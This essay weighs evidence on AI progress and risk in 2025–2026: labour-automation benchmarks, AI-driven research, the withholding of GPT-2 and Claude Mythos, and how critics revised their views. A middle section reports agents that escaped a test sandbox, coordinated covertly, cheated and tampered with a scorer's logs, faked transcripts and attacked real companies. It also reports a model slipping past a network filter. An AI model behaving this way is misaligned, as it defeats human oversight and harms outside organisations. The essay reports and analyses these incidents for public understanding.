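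When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the record in July 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on the 10 November leaderboard, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. That is a 16-fold rise in about 13 months, or a doubling roughly every three months. Newport was right about 2025, when agents failed at nearly all such work, but Marcus's "never" looks much weaker a year later.

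The Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, so a critic may suspect that it wants the numbers to be alarming. The best safeguard is that people judge the work and Scale AI's staff run the judging. When the center tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, GPT-5.5 scored 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people. GPT-5.5 had delivered a crude 3D model of a redesigned bathroom with attractive pictures, one of which came from an image generator and did not show the model. A judge could discover this only by opening the model. Some of the rise comes from better support for the agents. For the July results, the center added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, and raised the spending limit for Fable 5 to $150 a project. Paying users can do the same, so the improvement is real, but it is not due to the model alone.

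A score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not imply that AI can do whole digital professions. A freelancer also finds clients, works out what they want and adjusts when they change their minds. The next-best model on the November leaderboard scored only 21.3%.

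The index's results also limit what METR's chart can show about this kind of work. METR assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but on these projects AI was no less successful when the work took people longer. It failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours.

Any effect on earnings should appear unusually quickly in freelancing, because clients who no longer need a person can stop posting jobs. The blog SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles. They examined about 2.26 million contracts on the freelance platform Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. A freelancer's profile, education and ratings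 became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one.

Most of that fall came before any agent could complete even one in twenty of the index's projects. Clients evidently did not need an AI that could do a whole job, and may have used chatbots for cheap work they once paid for, such as translating a document. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200, within that range.

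Entry-level postings on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, but the whole market fell by 19.1%, so only the difference suggests an effect specific to beginners' work. Neither figure by itself shows that AI was the cause. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, is more positive and reports that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours, though both companies profit if clients and freelancers believe that.

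### Firms, young workers and revenue

AI is spreading more slowly across the economy as a whole. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and the share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, half of firms would use it by about 2031, though adoption often speeds up in the middle. The share counts a firm that drafts the occasional email with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its business around agents, so it is a poor measure of how heavily firms use AI.

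The consultancy McKinsey surveyed companies for *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August. Among those with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were putting agents into wider use, up from 27% a year before. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. Critics can fairly cite this, but executives are estimating an effect that their accounts don't record separately. The share also doesn't reflect the size of the effect, so it would not change if a company already reporting a gain saw that gain grow tenfold.

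Gains should also appear in profits last. He and colleagues compare their company's experience with the computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s, which paid off only after firms had changed how they worked and trained their people. Their own company needed ten months to double one measure of activity, under nearly ideal conditions. Flat profits in the summer of 2026 are to be expected whether agents are useless or are useful but arrived only in late 2025. Profits in 2028 would be much better evidence.

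Jobs could change sooner, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not claim that AI was destroying jobs in general, and the title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement".

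Economists disagree about why young workers have fallen behind. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back at about the time ChatGPT came out. That would have hurt young programmers regardless of what AI could do. An earlier version of the Stanford study controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, but this doesn't account for a glut of junior programmers across many healthy firms. Later data should help to separate the explanations. If interest rates and overhiring caused the gap, it should close as hiring recovers. If AI caused it, the gap should widen after late 2025, when agents improved, and spread to exposed jobs outside technology.

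AI companies' revenue has grown fastest of all. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported in late September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was nearly $70 billion. Reports seven weeks earlier had put it at just over $40 billion, so the higher figure needs confirming. Even so, revenue this high would be hard to explain if nobody found the products useful.

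However, revenue measures what customers spend on AI, not what they get from it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending per developer on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Reports of rapid sales growth at an AI company and modest output growth among its customers can therefore both be accurate.

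### AI that does AI research

In *AI 2027*, the main scenario of people who warn about advanced AI, the decisive steps happen inside a single company. Slow adoption elsewhere, whether measured by app downloads or by ordinary firms' profits, would hardly delay them. The relevant evidence comes from inside a few laboratories, and most of it consists of the companies' own claims, which critics of criti-hype tell readers to distrust.

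Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure covers work rated AL4 on Anthropic's own scale, meaning that Claude leads and people supervise. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which by its definition can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed still needed human help.

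Anthropic also disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. That is a reason for caution, because the Center for AI Safety's AI judge overstated two new models' success on freelance projects by a factor of two to three. Deciding who led a piece of research is a different task from judging a floor plan, so the error need not be as large, or even in the same direction, but outsiders cannot check. In Anthropic's favour, it also reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, a result that a company trying to impress investors would have no reason to invent.

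Outside figures for AI-written code are much lower than Anthropic's. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public AI projects of 224 organisations and finds traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code alone accounted for more than 5% of all public commits on GitHub in early 2026. Both figures are too low, because developers often submit AI-written code under their own names. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI's share of pull requests reached about 90% in April 2026. Dario Amodei had forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025. That came true about seven months late at this one company, which was very keen on AI, and nothing suggests that it was true of software in general.

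*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do the parts of research beyond writing code. The team gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agent had six days, $3,000 in credit for using the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

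The agents did all the engineering without help, but their judgment was poor. They proposed ideas much like the original authors', then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial data sets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the credit unspent. They had sent drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds without getting a recommendation to accept, and had responded mostly by adding caveats. The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

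The sample was only two papers, and the graders had already answered the question in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. The team also included two of the critics, Kapoor and Narayanan. The team published the grading, along with the agents' records for the paper that is now public, so others can dispute it. Stronger models have come out since, but METR's November tests found a similar weakness in designing useful experiments. The result is strong evidence that mid-2026 agents could not run a research project on their own, but weak evidence about what agents will be able to do by the end of 2027, the date in Aschenbrenner's forecast.

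Partial automation can still speed up research without doubling its pace. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to take over half the work in the same way, or speed up the rest considerably. Anthropic's 26% figure is therefore consistent with its failure to find a sustained doubling.

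### How strong the feedback has to be

AI has to do more than help improve AI for progress to run away. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how much more. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress speeds up without any growth in researchers or computing power. Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI algorithms, *Ȧ* for the rate at which it improves, and *C* for what the models can do. An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

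ε<sub>*Ȧ*,*A*</sub> + ε<sub>*Ȧ*,*C*</sub> × ε<sub>*C*,*A*</sub> > 1

The first term covers whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The second covers the feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which then speed up the search for algorithms. If the total is 0.9, doubling *A* multiplies the rate of improvement by 2<sup>0.9</sup> = 1.87, which is less than double, so percentage growth slows down. If the total is 1.1, the rate of improvement multiplies by 2.14 and percentage growth speeds up. AI can therefore keep improving itself while its percentage growth keeps falling.

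Cunningham and colleagues measured models' abilities with Epoch AI's capabilities index. They calculated that a self-sustaining acceleration would need each one-point rise in the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% since coding agents appeared. They add that the gain has been rising recently, so their model does not rule out such an acceleration soon.

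The 9% estimate is probably too high. Epoch puts the recent rise in its index at about 14 points a year, so a 9% gain per point would multiply research productivity by 3.3 in one year (1.09<sup>14</sup>). No field study has found a gain nearly that large in finished work. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge this. Still, engineers at the leading laboratories may well gain more than most, since they get the newest models first and know them best.

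Even a strong loop could stall if human judgment remains scarce or laboratories run short of computing power for experiments. Agents could also become excellent at improving test scores but gain little at other useful work, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues include in their model.

An acceleration in AI capabilities should become visible sooner than an effect on profits, because a company can put a better algorithm into its next model within months. If AI were already speeding up its own development in a self-reinforcing loop, the capabilities index should have risen at an increasing rate during 2026, but Epoch found a fairly steady pace since September 2024. That is evidence against a runaway loop so far, though slower growth in something else, such as computing power, could mask a weak one.

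Cunningham and colleagues say three figures would show much more: how fast algorithms are improving inside the laboratories, how the companies divide research spending between staff, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They believe the companies could measure and publish all three without giving away secrets.

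## Models held back as too dangerous, and the incidents of 2026

When a company withholds a model as too dangerous, its announcement is both a warning and an advertisement. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark took part in both. They were among those who signed OpenAI's announcement, and they later helped found Anthropic. Outsiders eventually tested both models and got very different results, though critics often treat the two cases as the same trick.

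### GPT-2, 2019

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI described GPT-2, which it had trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. The model could continue a prompt for a page or more. About half its attempts were reasonable when the topic was common online, but it could do badly on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages, so it published only a much smaller version. The company called this an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

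Many researchers found this ridiculous. Yann LeCun joked on Twitter that every new human can also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, and The Next Web quoted a researcher who complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. The outlet concluded that OpenAI had "manipulated the press", intentionally or not. The digital-rights group EFF thought the model was impressive but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. IEEE Spectrum reported that some people had suggested OpenAI exaggerated GPT-2's power on purpose, and quoted the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who called the technology "unremarkable".

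Not everyone in the field agreed with Lipton. The former OpenAI intern who wrote KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) had combed through an earlier language model's output in 2016, looking for a single plausible sentence, so GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns came as a shock.

OpenAI claimed less than the headlines, which said GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Its representatives said they did not know whether the model was dangerous, only that they weren't sure it was safe, and that they worried more about text generators in general.

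OpenAI soon began releasing the model in stages, publishing larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By August it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Some groups with less to gain from publicity were also cautious. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the largest versions of a similar system, as OpenAI noted in its six-month review.

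OpenAI published its findings and those of its partners when it released the full GPT-2 model. People rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 they gave the version already available. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that misuse was possible by tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every case.

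The people who mocked OpenAI for withholding GPT-2 were right about that model. It did little known harm, and withholding it gained a few months at most because others could build the same thing. But OpenAI also predicted in the announcement that performance would improve with more computing power and data, which GPT-3 and GPT-4 confirmed. Its forecast of cheap, fluent machine-written text also held up well.

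People remembered the failure. On 8 April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos, surprisetalk (2026) reposted the old headline *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release* on Hacker News. One commenter who said they loved OpenAI's coding tool still complained that some AI companies had been overhyping their models for years.

### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos generally available. As described in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to find and fix flaws in their systems before models with the same skills became common.

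Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning. In a test on flaws in an older version of Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos had produced 181.

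Zero-day flaws avoid the contamination that spoils benchmarks, since a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. But outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic kept the details secret and published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a document. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had the document when it published the hash.

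The claim of "thousands" of severe flaws also depended on extrapolation. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic hired those contractors and sent them the flaws it thought most severe, so the 198 were not a random sample.

Some commentators called the announcement marketing ahead of a share sale. The partners included some of the largest potential customers for AI, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A company that only wanted to sell an expensive product to large firms might have launched it in much the same way. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes two weeks of argument over whether Mythos marked a new era of hacking or was a fairly normal improvement that Anthropic had oversold.

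### What outsiders found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which sells no AI products, published the first independent results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

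A month later, a newer version of Mythos finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of improvement, because the April version had never finished it.

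AISI's simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks if someone gave it access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. That conclusion is narrower than much of the coverage of Mythos suggested, but it still concerns real attacks.

Gary Marcus argued that Mythos was close to the existing trend, and some evidence supports him. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that Mythos scored about as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's easier, single-skill tasks. Its time horizon was also not much longer than Opus 4.6's, though METR could give only a lower limit for Mythos.

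Long attacks are different. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, which adds that this could be a one-time jump. Marcus was roughly right about general ability and probably wrong about hacking. Even a model exactly on trend can be dangerous, because if ability doubles every few months, it can be the first to finish an attack that all its predecessors failed.

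GPT-5.5, from a rival company, also beat the trend within weeks of Mythos. This further supports the critics, because Mythos was less exceptional than Anthropic's announcement implied. Anthropic had itself predicted that other models would soon have the same skills, and gave this as its reason for hurrying to repair software.

Software maintainers could test Anthropic's claim most directly, since they decide whether a reported flaw is real. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 security flaws that Mythos had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security flaws in total in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The security specialist Bruce Schneier called 271 "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

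Mozilla assigns a high rating from the way the program crashes, without building an attack, so the rating does not mean that the flaw alone was enough to break into Firefox. A real attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Mozilla also saw many of the model's attempts fail against protections its engineers had added earlier. Some of the credit belongs to other models, including Opus 4.6, which also found flaws, and to software Mozilla's engineers had built to make each model test suspected flaws before reporting them. Mozilla wrote that a few months earlier, open-source projects had known AI reports mostly as "unwanted slop".

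Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer program built into a huge number of devices. In a May post reproduced on bubbles.town, he wrote that the excitement about Mythos "was primarily marketing". Mythos had found a flaw in curl, but he saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

curl's later history complicates his verdict. Its maintainers refused all security reports in July because the load had worn them out. In Stenberg (2026), *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, he announced 22 repairs for October, including the first flaw rated high since 2023. He did not say whether people or AI had found them. Then in November a scanning service that Anthropic runs, which may or may not use Mythos, reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl on a single morning. Stenberg's team accepted five, all of low severity, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*.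 It judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The last was the opposite of the truth, and following its advice would have created the very weakness it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 described a real defect, but only 5 described a real vulnerability. Stenberg said the reports were high in quality but far too often described defects as dangerous, which is similar to what critics say about the companies. He also thought most of the defects were theoretical and that no user had ever encountered them. He acknowledged that curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

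The Firefox and curl results are compatible. curl has about 185,000 lines of code, and people had already searched it with several AI tools. A web browser is far larger and has to run code from any site its user visits, so there was probably more left to find. Neither result suggests that the danger was imaginary, as it had largely been with GPT-2. It is less clear whether Mythos was special, and Mozilla's use of other models suggests that it was a strong model in a class that was improving quickly.

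On 6 October Anthropic widened access to its hacking-capable models, offering three tiers to vetted security professionals. It had restricted Mythos for six months, whereas OpenAI restricted GPT-2 for nine, but it continued to require vetting.

### Agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and its forensic team traced about 17,600 hostile actions in its logs. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

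The fullest outside account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring software accept the cheating, and some tried to tamper with its logs.

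About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas earlier accounts had assumed they wanted to steal the answers. At least one agent refused to take part after recognising the activity as malicious.

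The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake. Companies mostly monitor agents by reading transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did, so this finding may matter more than the size of the attack.

OpenAI could redact the investigators' report, but they wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Some readers complained that OpenAI's terms of access were too restrictive for the company to claim credit for an independent investigation. That is a fair complaint about the method, but the investigators took no payment and their findings were unflattering to OpenAI.

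Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. That month the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

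### Bad security or a small loss of control

Critics can explain all of this without attributing purposes to the software. The companies told agents to hack, connected them to the real internet by mistake, and failed to notice when they went too far. An agent told to break into practice targets may be unable to tell a real company from a simulated one. The word "misconfigured" in Anthropic's case supports this explanation, as does OpenAI's delay in recognising its own agents. The remedy would be ordinary security work, and saying that the agents "rebelled" would excuse the people who set up the tests. Critics of the 2023 pause letter made the same objection to describing software as if it were a person.

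People who warn about AI focus on the lack of human control. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to communicate, attack an outside company or tamper with logs, and for days nobody stopped them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last. The agents were only trying to get a better score on a test, but people who fear a loss of control have long argued that a trivial aim is enough to cause such behavior, because deceiving the supervisor can serve almost any aim.

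A reader of Cotra's essay offered the simpler explanation that the system was just trying very hard to finish its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator helped it do so. Critics can accept this explanation because it does not require malice or self-awareness. If it is right, the behaviour will return whenever cheating helps and a barrier is weak. The two explanations differ less over the July attack than over whether better barriers will be enough.

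Two pieces of later evidence bear on that. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot, Press Trust of India reported. A critic can answer that the new controls were also poor. Separately, AISI ran models in a simulation where security was the same for every model. GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, completed an unrequested attack on forbidden targets in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

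Since the security was identical, the rise must have come from the models. But AISI counted completed attacks, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried as often and failed more. In that case, greater skill would have made the same tendency more dangerous, a link between capability and loss of control that the critics' reading leaves out.

### What restraint cost the companies

In the summer and autumn of 2026, companies gave something up because of their warnings. If the warnings were only advertising, we would not expect them to give up much. The table uses OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Press Trust of India and Reuters.

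| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training of its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier forms of training | Several weeks for the training |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it trusted new safeguards |
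| September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |

Holding back a model or pausing training is evidence of what a company believes only if the company loses more than it gains in publicity. Holding back Mythos is weak evidence because Anthropic kept the customers most likely to pay and got headlines about a model too powerful for the public. A two-week training delay is also a small loss for a company of OpenAI's size. Outsiders cannot see whether a training run has stopped, so they have to take the company's word for how much it gave up.

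The sales figures don't show much sacrifice either, since OpenAI's reported revenue rose steeply during the weeks of the pauses. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, may have drawn customers regardless of what OpenAI did about safety. Epoch AI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI gave up one version of its flagship but continued the line.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as publicity. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within the limits people had set for it in internal tests. Calling a model too powerful can make it more appealing, but customers have reason not to buy an agent that doesn't follow instructions. The news also came out through a newspaper rather than a launch announcement, though companies sometimes leak on purpose.

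The advertising claim fits the launch of Mythos reasonably well, but it fits the Hugging Face attack and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra badly. A story about 700 agents organising an attack may make the technology sound formidable, and perhaps some investors like that. But companies buy agents to work inside their own systems, and an agent that breaks into a stranger's network is a poor advertisement to them. Hugging Face also disclosed the attack before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents, so OpenAI did not choose the moment or the subject.

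## How critics and warners revised their claims

By the autumn of 2026, critics and warners had three more years of evidence than when the pause letter came out. Some now make different claims, some make the same claims about newer systems, and a few have kept their conclusions but changed their reasons. Changing a forecast is not a fault, and a critic who has not changed hers may have had no reason to. But a revision helps readers only if some future event could show the new claim to be wrong. The person revising a claim also has to acknowledge the old one, because otherwise readers cannot tell how far to trust the new one.

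A person can admit to revising a prediction without making the new one testable, or the reverse. Suppose a forecaster who expected human-level AI in 2027 now says 2032 and does not mention the earlier date. The new prediction could still prove wrong, but his readers do not learn that he changed it. If he instead admits the change but says only that such AI will come eventually, he has been candid, but his new prediction can never be proved wrong.

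### Bender and Hanna in 2025 and 2026

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, have changed their position least and still make the advertising and distraction claims of 2023. They published a book, *The AI Con*, in 2025 and discussed it that autumn in the KQED podcast episode *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*. Bender said that "boosters" and "doomers" both think AI is a single thing that is about to arrive and that nobody can stop, but boosters expect it to solve every problem and doomers expect it to kill everyone. Hanna thought it was wrong to ask people for their "p(doom)", their estimated probability of catastrophe, when others were already using automated systems to make fake pornography and choose military targets in Gaza.

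Hanna said that the two camps are often the same people, and gave the example of *AI 2027*, whose lead author she said works at OpenAI. That was wrong, because the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left the company in 2024. He quit in protest at what he saw as reckless development, according to CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* The mistake matters because she was arguing that such people do not really oppose building AI.

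In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (May 2026), Bender and Hanna reviewed a panel Senator Bernie Sanders had held on the existential threat of AI. One panellist, David Krueger, said the fear of losing control concerned agents, not chatbots. Bender described agents as "synthetic text extruding machines" that people had hooked up to other software so that "random actions" would happen in the world.

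Most of that description concerns what the systems are, so no test can refute it, but the word "random" can be tested. Claude Mythos Preview had already finished the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company's network, and random actions would never get that far. Bender may have meant only that a model draws each word from a range of likely ones, which is true but does not limit what an agent can do.

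Hanna also said that what an agent does depends on the connections and control people give it, and this point fits the incidents of 2026 much better. OpenAI's staff chose to run hacking agents behind a barrier that failed, so by her account the responsibility stays with them. This doesn't contradict the warners, because Krueger feared that companies would hand over that control.

Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, spoke of an "overwhelming scientific consensus" against the extinction warnings. The economics blogger Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, cites a 2023 survey of 800 published AI researchers. About a third of them put the chance of human extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more. Even if they are all wrong, their answers show that there is no consensus against the warnings.

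### From snake oil to normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter was called AI Snake Oil when they criticised the pause letter. They renamed it AI as Normal Technology after the success of their April 2025 essay, and published a guide to the essay there that September. They said they were turning from AI's present effects to its medium-term future. The old name referred to products that don't work, but they now compare AI to electricity and say that only people in Silicon Valley could see this as scepticism. The change is partly one of subject, but they do accept that AI can do a great deal and will probably do much more.

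Their argument has an economic half and a safety half. The economic half divides the path from invention to social change into four stages, which Narayanan illustrates with software in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay. Researchers develop a method, such as language models. Companies build products with it, such as a code editor. Individuals start using the product, for instance to make simple apps. Finally, the wider world adapts, perhaps until everyone has highly personalised software. Each stage has its own speed limit. Users change their habits slowly but predictably, while institutions may hardly change at all. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology. A better model speeds up only the first stage, so the economy could change slowly even if AI improved very fast.

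The safety half of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument separates capability from power. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that talk of "intelligence" and "superintelligence" blurs the two. A system may be capable of something but lack the access to do it, because people decide what access to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control, and expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work. In the guide they add that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They also think people can keep AI under control without getting it to share their aims, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They note that a reader can accept either half of the argument without the other.

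It is not obvious what evidence would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They wrote that a breakthrough should not make anyone doubt it, just as disappointment with GPT-5 should not make anyone adopt it. By that standard, AI's results in mathematics or on benchmarks cannot refute them. They had also introduced their essay, "AI as Normal Technology", as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", which sounds even harder to test. But they do commit themselves to some claims. When the *AI 2027* team asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much like 2025. They also repeated their predictions about political forecasting and persuasion. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

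Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that "we were wrong" to attribute people's feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast to a cognitive bias. New features reach hundreds of millions of people at once, so everyone constantly has to decide whether to use them, whereas people in the 1990s had years to get used to the internet. They still deny that actual use is growing fast. Nearly a year after ChatGPT got reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

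Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report a later development that complicates the ChatGPT figure. GPT-5 decided automatically when to reason at length, and the use of reasoning models rose dramatically. OpenAI had removed the barrier by changing its product, without users having to learn anything. Where one person uses a chatbot alone, then, the later stages may depend more on the technology than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows. A hospital's liability rules are a much stronger barrier.

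### Replies to the normal-technology view

Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He was surprised that they had barely mentioned recursive self-improvement, which he considered the central issue. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the systems, so a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They also think that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

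Their answer works better for a hospital than for an AI company. A company that uses AI to build its next model does not need customers or regulators to adopt anything, so most of the barriers in the last two stages disappear. The company still has limited computing power and must wait for experiments to finish. Those limits may well hold back self-improvement, but nobody has shown that they necessarily will.

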